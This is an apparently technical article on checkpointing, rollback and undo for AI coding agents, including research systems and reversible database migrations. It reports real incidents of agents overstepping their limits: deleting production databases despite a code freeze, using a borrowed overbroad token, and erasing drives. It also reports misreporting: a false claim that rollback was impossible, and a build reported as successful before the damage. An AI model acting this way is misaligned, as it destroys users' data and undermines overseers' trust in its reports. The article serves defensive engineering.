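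### Conditions for a safe restore

An agent that resumes from an old checkpoint may repeat an action it has already taken, or take one that conflicts with it. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, worked out exactly when an agent system should allow such a step. Their method relies on a record of past actions that the agent can't alter. In plain terms, a restore, fork or merge is safe if:

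- earlier actions still count, so the agent can't get a second authorization for a one-time action or authorize something that conflicts with an earlier one
- the agent can still finish every result that the task requires, unless it has already finished that result or whoever required it has agreed to drop it
- any tool call that overlaps with the change follows either the old rules or the new ones, not a mixture.

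In one example, a school lets an agent buy one laptop, with one approval and one payment. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the approval and authorizes payment to supplier R, then restores the checkpoint to consider supplier L. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent might request a second approval or pay L as well. With a protected record of both, the system can reuse the first approval and block the second payment. The same rule applies if the agent tries to merge its work on supplier L into the current task.

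Before paying anyone, the agent could safely fork the task to explore both suppliers, as long as the system allowed only one payment. But if the school's policy ruled out R, the system would have to reject the fork, because keeping only the branch for L would drop an option the school had asked for.

The record must also show which calls refer to the same real action. A restored request to approve purchase 42 looks the same whether it repeats the old approval or asks for a new one. Zheng and colleagues proved that no checker can always give the right answer without this information.

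Core parts of the method have been proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the checker has been run through 19 tests. The method would be difficult to apply to a coding agent with an open shell, because the relevant calls and their possible orders have to be known in advance. An editor could still use a simpler version, such as recording that a migration has run and warning the developer if a restored agent tries to run it again.

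### When the restore button is missing or fails

Sometimes the restore button is missing by design. In *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor's staff explained that cloud and background sessions don't have one because the agent's changes are in a remote environment, not the local workspace. In local chats, the button appears when the developer hovers over a message other than the most recent one. The agent must also have finished its work and edited files after that message.

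Cursor has also had a recurring bug that hides the button when it should appear. In *Restore checkpoint disappeared in Cursor*, about version 3.3.30, a user reported losing seven hours of coding because of it. Staff said restarting the editor would bring the button back, and that they had fixed similar bugs several times.

In July 2026, restarting no longer brought back the missing restore button for some users. One of them, Michael_Dokken, reported in *Revert/Restore Checkpoint Button Missing* that reinstalling Cursor did not help either. Others found that the button worked in version 3.9.16 but was still missing in version 3.16.29, built in August. Staff gave no date for a fix.

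Checkpoints may still exist when the Restore Checkpoint button is missing. Michael_Herr found about 69 checkpoint folders on disk, and the agent could restore files by copying them from those folders. In *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, staff suggested scrolling slowly through the whole chat to load older turns, or sending a short new message.

Staff also recommended VS Code's Local History, which keeps earlier versions of individual files. However, in *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry*, staff explained that it depends on the editor's save events, which some agent edits bypass. There they recommended checkpoints as the intended way to undo agent changes. A developer could therefore find that neither method works. Git is the more reliable fallback, but only for developers who have committed their work, and Michael_Dokken's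 projects didn't use Git.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent systems, including 26 coding agents. Only 19 reports describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback succeeded fully in one of 15 reports. These figures probably overstate how often rollback fails, because people are more likely to post about lost work than about a restore that worked.

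## Effects that checkpoints miss

The column rename had side effects, meaning results other than recorded file edits, including the lost subscription levels and the chat notice. For side effects that VS Code's checkpoints don't reverse, such as deployments, Microsoft refers developers to the recovery controls of whichever service the agent used. Some services have good controls, but none can reverse an effect when the harm is that someone has learned something.

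### What undoing an action would take

Side effects fall into four classes, according to what it would take to undo them.

The most general remedy is to restore the earlier state from a copy saved before the agent acted. This works whatever the agent did, as long as the copy survived, but it discards anything written after the copy was made.

An exact inverse is an operation that recovers the old state from the new one without a saved copy. Moving a file back to its old folder is an example. An exact inverse exists only if no two starting states could have led to the same result. The command `sed -i 's/plan/tier/g'` has no exact inverse because, once it has run, a "tier" that used to be "plan" looks the same as one that was always there. Running the command with the two words swapped would turn "frontier" into "fronplan".

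Compensation is a new action that offsets the result of an earlier one. For example, a refund returns the money, but the payment still happened. Some effects cannot be undone or offset.

The same command can fall into different classes depending on who has a copy and how much time has passed:

| Action | Class | Best remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a package | Saved copy, in part | Reinstall the versions in the old lock file | Anything the package's install script did |
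| Deleting an ignored `.env` file | Saved copy or nothing | Find another copy | Nothing, if the copy is current |
| Discarding uncommitted work with `git restore` | Usually nothing | Find a copy outside Git | Edits made since that copy |
| Dropping a column | Saved copy or nothing | Restore a database backup | Data entered since the backup |
| Pushing a commit | Compensation | Push a commit that reverses it | The original, in the history and on colleagues' machines |
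| Sending a message | Compensation | Send a correction | Whatever readers did in the meantime |
| Exposing a secret | Nothing for the exposure | Replace the secret | Any use of the old one before then |

Uninstalling a package often doesn't fully reverse the installation. Installing it may have changed the versions of other packages, and the package may have run a script with all the developer's permissions.

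Most passwords lost with an ignored `.env` file can be replaced with some effort, but if the file held the only copy of an encryption key, the data encrypted with that key is lost too.

The exact Git command an agent runs can affect whether uncommitted work survives. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user gave the agent a list of changed files and told it not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography, which deleted several new entries that the user had never committed. Neither Git nor Cursor's history had a copy. Cursor's staff called this a known issue. The file then matched the last commit, so it no longer appeared in Git's diff. If the user had staged the entries, a plain `git restore` would have brought back the staged version.

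Razumovskiy, in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, described what looked like the same loss. Uncommitted work from a two-and-a-half-hour session vanished, and the agent continued from the last commit. But `git stash` saves changes before removing them, so `git stash pop` can restore them. Cursor's staff said the stash was unrelated to checkpoints and was probably caused by a bug in an internal operation.

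How fully a message or commit can be undone depends more on how soon the developer acts than on which command they use. Deleting an agent's chat notice about a rename after ten seconds might undo it completely. After an hour, the developer has to find out who has already renamed things because of it, which requires a record of what the agent sent and where. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's external commitments should stay traceable to the records that authorized them. Its survey of 435 works found that research had concentrated more on storing and retrieving an agent's state than on recovering it.

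### Running the migration backwards

Developers often write migrations in pairs, one to change the database's structure and one to change it back. For the column rename, the pair would look like this:

```sql
-- forwards
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN tier text;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN plan;

-- backwards
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN plan text;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN tier;
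```

Take two customers, Ana and Ben:

| Moment | Column | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the migration | plan | pro | basic |
| After running it forwards | tier | empty | empty |
| After running it backwards | plan | empty | empty |

The backwards migration recreates the column "plan" because the file contains its name and type. The values were stored only in the table, so they were lost when the old column was deleted. With 3 subscription levels and 1,000 customers, the column could have been filled in 3<sup>1000</sup> ways, and the migration produces the same empty column for all of them, so the original values can't be worked out from the result.

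The empty column may cause an error that somebody notices. If the developer gave the new "plan" column a default value, such as "basic", every customer would seem to have a valid subscription, and Ana would lose hers without an error.

The agent could have avoided this by running `ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN plan TO tier`, which keeps the values and can be exactly reversed. It could also have copied the values across before dropping the old column. A developer who knew databases might have spotted the problem in the migration file, but the agent ran the migration in the same turn, before anyone had reviewed the diff.

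Restoring a checkpoint can also put the remaining data at risk. It removes the migration file from the project, but the database keeps the new structure and usually a record that the migration ran. Developers call this kind of mismatch drift. Prisma, which makes software for managing database migrations, says that for years its tool responded to drift by prompting developers to reset the database, with the warning "All data will be lost". Prisma stopped offering resets in version 6.5. Before then, a developer who accepted the reset to repair one empty column would have lost the data in every other column too.

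The database in the example is a local copy, so the developer can probably reload it from test data. The agents in the next two cases deleted production databases, which hold the live data of a working application.

### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the production database, which SaaStr says contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. Neither SaaStr nor Fortune (2025) gives the exact command the agent ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

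The agent could do it because Replit used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realized. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze was only text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit enforced it.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's explanation that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. The model generated that explanation after the event, and neither account offers other evidence for it. The agent also wrote, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback wouldn't work. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack cited, a rollback also reverted database changes. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got the data back. Fortune says Lemkin recovered it "manually", which may mean without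 the agent's help.

The checkpoint could therefore restore the lost data, and the greater danger was that Lemkin would believe the agent and not try it. The same button would do less today, because Replit's optional database rollback now covers only the development database. The production database is separate and has its own restore procedure. An agent working in development should no longer be able to delete live data this way, but if live data is lost, the ordinary rollback won't bring it back.

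### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday, 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent had been working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It sent a single `volumeDelete` call to Railway, the company that hosted the database, which deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that stored the data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published the call in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

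The agent authorized the call with a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane wrote that Railway didn't let customers restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but admitted that the process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. The call deleted the volume immediately, whereas deleting it on Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo the deletion.

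Both companies agree on the call, the token and the deletion. The reason for the deletion comes from the agent, which told Crane, when asked, that it had guessed the call would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treated this as a confession "on the record". It may be accurate, but a model can give a convincing explanation of its actions whether or not the explanation is true, so the call itself is much better evidence.

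A Cursor checkpoint would have had nothing to restore, because the call changed no file in the project. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. PocketOS then spent Saturday helping its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars.

Crane believed the newer backups were gone because Railway kept them in the volume the agent had deleted. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway eventually recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered all the data, but doesn't say which copy it used.

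Other customers could not count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted through the same call on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to such calls (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

### Two drives erased by clean-up commands

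In November 2025, Tassos M, a photographer in Greece, was using the Antigravity editor to build a program that sorted pictures by rating. While trying to clear the project's cache, the agent erased the D drive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the drive without asking for confirmation. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the editor was in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking the user. The deletion bypassed the recycle bin and attempts at recovery largely failed, but most of the photographer's work was also on another drive.

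In July 2026, another Antigravity user told the agent to delete the working folders it had created during the session. According to the user's post, *CRITICAL BUG*, the agent instead deleted personal files and parts of Windows from the C drive. The agent said it had run `rmdir /s /q \`, where the backslash means the top of the current drive. That would explain the damage, but the thread contains no independent log to confirm the command. The command in the November case also comes from logs that the AI itself reviewed.

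The July user's account also changes. In the first post, the user describes a total loss and a command that ran without confirmation. In a later post, the user says that Antigravity often asked for permission, that they had got used to granting it, and that cloud storage had preserved most of the files. The user still had to reinstall Windows.

This time the agent's advice was good. It recommended turning off the computer so that Windows wouldn't overwrite the deleted files, and checking OneDrive for synced copies.

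A checkpoint of the project would have covered very little of either drive. In the July case, the checkpoint might not have survived, because agents such as Gemini CLI keep their checkpoints in the user's home folder, which on Windows is normally on the C drive. The copies that helped were in places the command couldn't reach. Cloud syncing is a risky substitute for a backup because it can also copy deletions.

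### Source files emptied by a script

_Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, reported a loss inside the project itself. The agent was reorganizing the code for a hardware device and ran a command equivalent to this line of Python on each file:

```python
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

The line empties each file before reading it, although it appears to read the text, transform it and write it back. Python runs `open(path, "w")` first, which erases the contents, so the second `open` reads an empty file. About 54 source files lost their contents, and many were left with only a line break.

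The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the script did. Git's diff showed some 6,000 deleted lines. _Z11 tried Antigravity's option to undo changes up to that point, but it had no visible effect and gave no error. Restoring the files from Git worked but discarded all uncommitted work. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for more details, so the cause of the failed undo remains unknown.

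In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, a user of a September 2025 version of Cursor reported that the agent wiped files. The lost contents didn't appear among the chat's changes, and they could be recovered only with Git, not with Restore Checkpoint.

### What the losses have in common

In each of these cases, the agent had far more access than its task required. PocketOS's token for web domains could delete a database, and a command to clear a cache ran with user permissions that allowed it to erase a drive. Instructions didn't make up for the excess access. Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes was in capital letters, and PocketOS had safety rules in its project configuration. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. Both companies had only preferences in place when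 the agent deleted their data.

Backups were often exposed to the same command or credential as the original data. Keeping a backup on another disk is not enough if the same token can delete it. PocketOS lost access to its database and recent backups through one call. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that deleted a cloud database along with its snapshots.

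Agents have also acted on the wrong target. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a production environment for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, Windows folder links through which a deletion can reach files stored elsewhere.

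It's hard to say how common such losses are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products, and a count of incidents doesn't show how many sessions had none.

A better checkpoint would have helped most with the emptied source files and the bibliography, where a snapshot of the whole folder just before each command would have preserved the uncommitted work. It would also have saved the photographer's project, if the editor had stored the snapshot on another drive, but not the rest of the D drive. SaaStr could have restored its database from a checkpoint it already had.

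A diff comparing the files before and after the command, rather than with the last commit, could have revealed the missing bibliography entries, but the user would still have needed a copy to restore them. Neither a diff nor a checkpoint of the project's files could have helped PocketOS, because those files never changed. Whether PocketOS kept its data depended on what the token allowed, how quickly Railway carried out the deletion and whether Railway had another copy.

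## Ways to undo commands, database changes and external actions

In most of those losses, the agent's command acted directly on the developer's working copy of the data. An editor or operating system can instead keep a command's changes in a separate place where they can be discarded, or save whatever the command is about to overwrite. Neither method can bring back a message that has left the machine, so external actions can only be held until someone approves them or offset afterwards.

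### File-system layers

A file-system layer records changes to files whichever program makes them, so it captures changes made by shell commands and scripts, which checkpoints based on edit tools miss. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of layer as part of its design for a shell in which a model turns requests in ordinary language into commands.

An overlay keeps the new versions of files:

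1. The system puts an empty layer over the existing files.
2. When the command changes a file, the system writes the new version to the layer and leaves the original alone.
3. If the user commits the change (accepts it, which has nothing to do with Git here), the system copies the layer's contents over the originals.
4. If the user aborts it, the system deletes the layer.

An inverse overlay keeps the old versions:

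1. Before the command changes a file, the system saves the old version in a layer.
2. The command changes the real file.
3. If the user commits the change, the system deletes the saved versions.
4. If the user aborts it, the system copies them back.

Suppose the agent in the column rename runs `python update_fixtures.py`, which changes "plan" to "tier" in a file of test data:

| Moment | Overlay: real file | Overlay: layer | Inverse overlay: real file | Inverse overlay: layer |
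|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the script | plan | empty | plan | empty |
| After the script | plan | tier | tier | plan |
| After a commit | tier | deleted | tier | deleted |
| After an abort | plan | deleted | plan | deleted |

With an overlay, the agent's tests read "tier" after the script runs, but a development server running outside the layer still reads "plan". The server gets the new data only after a commit, when the overlay can no longer undo the change. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues wanted users to be able to work with a change for a while before deciding whether to keep it, because people who didn't write a command may notice its mistakes late. Uncommitted overlays also accumulate, so after 40 commands the system may have to search 40 layers to find a file.

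Inverse overlays avoid both problems, and their main requirement is extra disk space. A user could undo one early command, or restore a single file, and keep everything done since. Version numbers would show whether a later command had changed the same file, but not whether a newer package depends on the one the user is about to remove. Inverse overlays also share the drawback of write-first editing, which is that other programs can use a change before anyone has checked it. NaSh is only a design, so there are no measurements of how well this works.

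Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built and tested YoloFS, a file system that, like an overlay, holds back new versions of files. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it notices damage. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and commits or aborts them, because the agent can't commit its own work. YoloFS keeps old snapshots in a journal, separate from the structure it uses to find files, so a long history doesn't slow it down.

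YoloFS covers the whole file system, including files outside the project, which the project's Git repository doesn't record. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues collected from public reports, 42% involved harm outside the project. An agent can also delete the Git history by deleting the `.git` folder.

The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the task, and only the user's final review could have stopped it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they needed fewer responses from the user with it. Eleven tasks are too few to reliably estimate how often agents will undo damage, but they show that agents can use an undo function when they get an accurate list of what a command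 did.

No layer can undo a read, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive paths, such as the one holding the developer's SSH key.

### Isolated copies of the project

Developers can also give the agent a separate folder or machine and adopt the result only if they like it. The usual tool for this is a Git worktree:

1. `git worktree add ../rename-tier -b rename-tier` creates a second folder with the project's tracked files, on a new branch.
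2. The agent does the column rename in that folder and commits it to the branch.
3. The developer compares the branch with the main one, then merges it or deletes both the folder and the branch.

A worktree separates less than it may appear to:

| Item | Separate in each worktree? |
|---|---|
| Tracked files | Yes |
| Staged changes and current branch | Yes |
| Commits, branches and stashes | No |
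| Ignored files such as `.env` | Yes, but missing from the new folder at first |
| Local database, network ports and home folder | No |

The application won't start without the settings in the missing `.env` file, so the developer or the agent copies the file into the new folder. The copy contains the address of the same local database, so when the agent runs the migration from the new folder, it drops the column "plan" for both folders, and the application in the original folder stops working. A worktree also doesn't confine the agent, which can still run a command on any file the developer's account can reach.

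Each worktree also needs its own copy of every tracked file. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes this as wasteful for projects with large binary files and instead uses copy-on-write, where branches share a file until one of them changes it and gets its own copy. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) applies the same technique to agents that try several solutions in parallel. Once the first branch commits, the system invalidates the others because the files they started from have changed. *Sandlock* (2026) confines a single command and captures its changes, which can be committed, discarded or kept for later once the command ends.

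A container or virtual machine can isolate the database too, if the database runs inside it. But a developer who wants to keep the result usually copies out only the source files. Any database migration then has to run again on the real database, where it may behave differently.

The main objection to isolation is that it can hide faults that appear only against real services. For example, after the agent cuts the timeout from 30 seconds to 5, every test passes in an isolated copy because a stand-in for the payment service answers in milliseconds. If the real service sometimes takes 8 seconds, the fault appears only after release. Isolation can also prevent tests from running. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some agents then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users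 turn the sandbox off.

Services can partly answer this objection by offering dry runs, which check a request without carrying it out. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes as examples in their paper on *GoEX*, an early system for running agents' actions. A dry run may catch a missing permission, but it wouldn't catch the slow payment. For that, the developer needs a trial against the real service, perhaps with one test customer. The objection is a good reason to run such a trial after the isolated tests, but not to skip those tests, since the isolated database would have revealed the lost subscription levels without harming anyone.

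### Transactions, branches and earlier points in time

A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. In PostgreSQL, a transaction can include changes to a table's structure, so the agent could have tried the migration like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN tier text;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN plan;
SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE tier IS NULL;
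ROLLBACK;
```

The fourth line counts the customers without a subscription level, which here is all of them. The agent would detect the error, and `ROLLBACK` would restore the column "plan" with its values. MySQL doesn't offer this protection, because it commits automatically when it runs `ALTER TABLE`.

A transaction works well for a check that takes a second, but less well when a developer takes much longer to review the change, because other queries that need the table may have to wait until the transaction ends. GoEX let users either keep the transaction open, which guarantees the undo, or commit at once and rely on a reverse operation written by the model. Patil and colleagues note that committing at once lets other users carry on, but that the model's reverse operation may not undo the change correctly.

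#### Database branches

A database branch is a second version of a database that shares the original's stored data until one of them changes. The developer creates a branch, gives the agent its address, and lets the agent run the migration and the tests there. If the migration loses data, the developer deletes the branch. If it works, it is still simplest to delete the branch and run the tested migration on the real database, because merging the branch would mean reconciling it with any changes customers had made in the meantime.

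*Zeta-Lite* (2026) points out that without branches, an agent has to copy the entire database, work in a scratch table or keep its own undo log. A scratch table doesn't cover changes to the database's structure, which are the kind a migration makes.

Database products differ a lot in how well they handle many branches. *BranchBench* (2026) found that Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, but that Dolt's reads became up to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes a search in which an agent tried 1,000 steps, many of them on separate branches. Neon completed 3% of the steps before reaching its branch limit, and a PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt completed 17% in two hours. *Git4Data* (September 2026) reports better results from a test in which 1,000 agents each forked the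 database. Creating the forks added almost no overhead, and the bottleneck was the agents' work on them. These limits hardly matter to a developer who wants to try one migration, because that takes only one branch.

#### Point-in-time restore

If nobody took precautions, a point-in-time restore may still recover the data. The database server keeps a full copy from some earlier date and a log of every change since. To undo the migration that dropped the column at 14:04, it loads the copy and replays the log up to 14:03. This also removes every order that customers placed after 14:03. A developer can avoid losing those orders by restoring to a second database and copying only the "plan" values back.

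On Replit, a checkpoint saves the contents of the database, but a rollback doesn't restore them unless the developer selects "Database" under "Additional rollback options". Even then, the production database requires a separate point-in-time restore. After the column rename, a default rollback would create the same mismatch between code and database as Undo All.

The default is reasonable for someone who wants to discard a bad page layout and keep the test customers they just entered, but it is wrong for a change that includes a migration. The rollback screen would be safer if it warned the developer when the database's structure had changed since the checkpoint.

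### A column migration that can go backwards

The original migration lost data because it dropped the old column in the same step that added the new one. A safer version takes four steps:

```sql
-- 1. Add
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN tier text;

-- 2. Copy, once the application writes to both columns
UPDATE customers SET tier = plan;

-- 3. Switch: the application now reads "tier"

-- 4. Drop, perhaps weeks later
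ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN plan;
```

The application has to start writing to both columns before the copy. Otherwise, a customer who upgrades just after the copy would have the new level in one column and the old level in the other. The application keeps writing to both until shortly before the drop.

Each step has its own way back:

| Last step completed | How to go back | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
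| Add | Drop "tier" | None |
| Copy | Stop writing to "tier", then drop it | None |
| Switch | Read "plan" again | None |
| Drop | Add "plan" again and copy the values from "tier" | None, if "tier" is complete |

This version also makes file checkpoints much safer. If the developer restores the old code after the switch, the "plan" column it needs is still there, with up-to-date values. The extra column does no harm, but it goes out of date because the old code writes only to "plan". The developer therefore has to repeat the copy before trying the rename again.

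A single `RENAME COLUMN` command is simpler and also loses no data. But the old code stops working as soon as the command runs, so the developer has to restore the code and the database together. That is easy enough on a local database with one user, but the four steps are worth the extra work on a live system, where the old and new versions of an application may run side by side for several minutes during an update.

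An agent could safely do the first three steps in one turn. The drop should require a separate action approval, given after the developer has reviewed the change and used the application for a while.

### Compensation and sagas

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents in June 2026. Only 27 of them (6%) offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Fewer than 27 can undo an external action, because the count includes systems that only revert an agent's own memory and others that compensate for the steps of an unfinished workflow.

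The usual method for undoing external actions comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into short ones and gives each a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. A saga then cancels the bookings in reverse order, first the hotel and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

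Unlike a database transaction, a saga makes its changes visible before it finishes. If a saga books a flight and later cancels the booking, the airline has already sold the seat, so someone else may have missed it, and the cancellation may cost money.

#### GoEX and the search for an inverse

A saga requires each action to be paired with one that offsets it. In traditional software, a programmer writes the pairs in advance, but an agent can choose from hundreds of actions in any order. GoEX, from April 2024, was an early attempt to solve this for language models. When the agent calls a web service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If there isn't one, it has the model write one, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues intended to let the model be wrong "at most once" about each kind of call. Developers who couldn't accept even one mistake could fill in the table themselves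 and restrict the agent to the calls in it.

GoEX sometimes needs more than the name of the reverse call to undo an action. Undoing a chat message, for example, also requires specifying which message to delete and how many.

For databases and files, GoEX could test an inverse before relying on it. The model wrote a small imitation of the database, and GoEX ran the action and its inverse on it in a container. This would catch the faulty column migration only if the imitation contained customers with subscription levels and the test compared those levels before and after. With an empty table, dropping "plan" and adding it again would pass the test. Patil and colleagues published no measurements, so we don't know how often the model's inverses were right.

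For actions with no inverse, such as sending an email, GoEX limited the possible damage by giving the agent only the credentials that the request seemed to need. It selected them by searching the user's prompt for the name of the service.

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues suggest that a service's reply to a request should include instructions for undoing the action and a deadline for doing so. If one request set off several others, the earliest deadline would apply to all of them. Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting a database volume is a simple version of this idea.

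#### When compensation fails

A compensating action is also an external action, so it can fail too. If the agent tries to cancel a hotel booking, for example, the hotel's website may be down or the deadline for free cancellation may have passed. The agent may also lack permission. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore treats compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorization, and doesn't attempt it automatically.

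RAC, a system by Perera and colleagues, automates recovery from failed tool calls. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC goes through the log in reverse and runs the compensating action for each completed call. The developer or the toolmaker can specify which action compensates for which call, and a language model can do so if neither has.

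In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people and cancel the first two bookings when the third failed, which it always did. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC cancelled both in two of three runs. An ordinary agent never did, even when instructed to clean up after failures. SagaLLM, which plans the whole task in advance, succeeded once, although Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to run it. With the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs, which the researchers attributed to hallucination. Three runs are too few to show which model is better at this, but they show that compensation remains unreliable when a model has to work out which action undoes another.

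RAC handles missing and failed compensations badly. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. In the column rename, it would leave the chat notice in place unless someone had paired "post message" with "delete message". If a compensation fails, the published procedure stops and reports the error to the user, so changes from earlier steps may also remain in place.

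The standard reply to this objection is to make compensations safe to repeat. Each request has a unique key, and the service ignores a second request with the same key, so the system can retry the hotel cancellation without cancelling anything twice. If retrying doesn't work, a person has to take over and can use the log to see what remains to be undone. None of this helps if the service offers no way to cancel, which is a good reason to delay the action.

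### Holding actions back until approval

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, delay external actions until the whole task is ready for a decision:

1. When a task starts, Cordon opens a transaction that covers all the agent's tool calls.
2. Changes to files go to a separate copy, which later steps of the task can read.
3. Messages and other external actions go to an outbox, and Cordon doesn't send them yet.
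4. Cordon records which results each action depended on. If a message summarizes a log that contained a password, the record connects the two.
5. At the end, it checks everything together and asks for approval where its rules require it.
6. It then either adopts the files and sends the messages, or discards both.

For the column rename, this would keep the notice out of the team's chat until the developer accepted the rename. If the developer rejected it, the notice would never appear, and nobody would need to send a correction.

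To test Cordon, Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which each step looked reasonable but the combination did harm, such as a routine command that also changed a sensitive settings file. An unprotected agent did the harm in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers had designed the workflows around the kind of risk it is meant to detect, so it probably wouldn't stop every attack designed by someone else. Cordon didn't make agents worse at harmless tasks. They solved 90% of a set of customer service tasks with it and 87.5% without it, and all of a set of terminal tasks either way.

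The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when a user approved every request and 23.6 seconds when the user rejected risky actions, because the work ended sooner.

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of undoing files, using five scripted failures and 15 trials for each method:

| Method | Median rollback time | Median file differences left | Trials in which work could resume |
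|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The last column is more useful than the times, which don't matter much to a person at an editor. Cordon's time also leaves out its preparation before the failure. Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git didn't track. With the clean command added, Git removed these files in most cases but couldn't restore changed file permissions.

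Delaying an action also delays any reply the agent needs from it. If the agent needs the number of a new support ticket to write the next line of code, it has to wait or guess. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues propose running everything that doesn't depend on the reply, and asking the user only when that has finished. They estimate that one data analysis script with four calls to outside services would then prompt the user once.

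Cordon can undo only what passes through it. It blocks tools whose effects it can't observe, or records that they have crossed its boundary. Once it has sent a message, it can only help compensate for the effects. Holding back file changes doesn't make a migration on a separate database server reversible, so the developer would still need a database transaction or branch.

### When later work depends on the step being undone

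Even if every step can be undone, undoing just one can leave the rest inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up three people's calendars, proposes some times, picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The system can easily restore the lookup step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of proposed times may not include the one in the invitations.

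DART decides whether to allow such a restore. It identifies the step that failed and finds its saved points. It rules out a point if later, completed work has used the step's output, or if restoring it would mean going back past an action that the rules treat as irreversible. It then restores the latest remaining point. If none remain, it does not allow the restore and reruns the whole task instead.

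Yang and colleagues injected failures into agents that handled navigation, scheduling forms and diagnosis. The table covers the cases in which the agent had already completed work that the recovery needed to preserve, and gives the median number of actions repeated:

| Test | Run the whole task again | Restore the start of the failed step | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | Failed | 1 |
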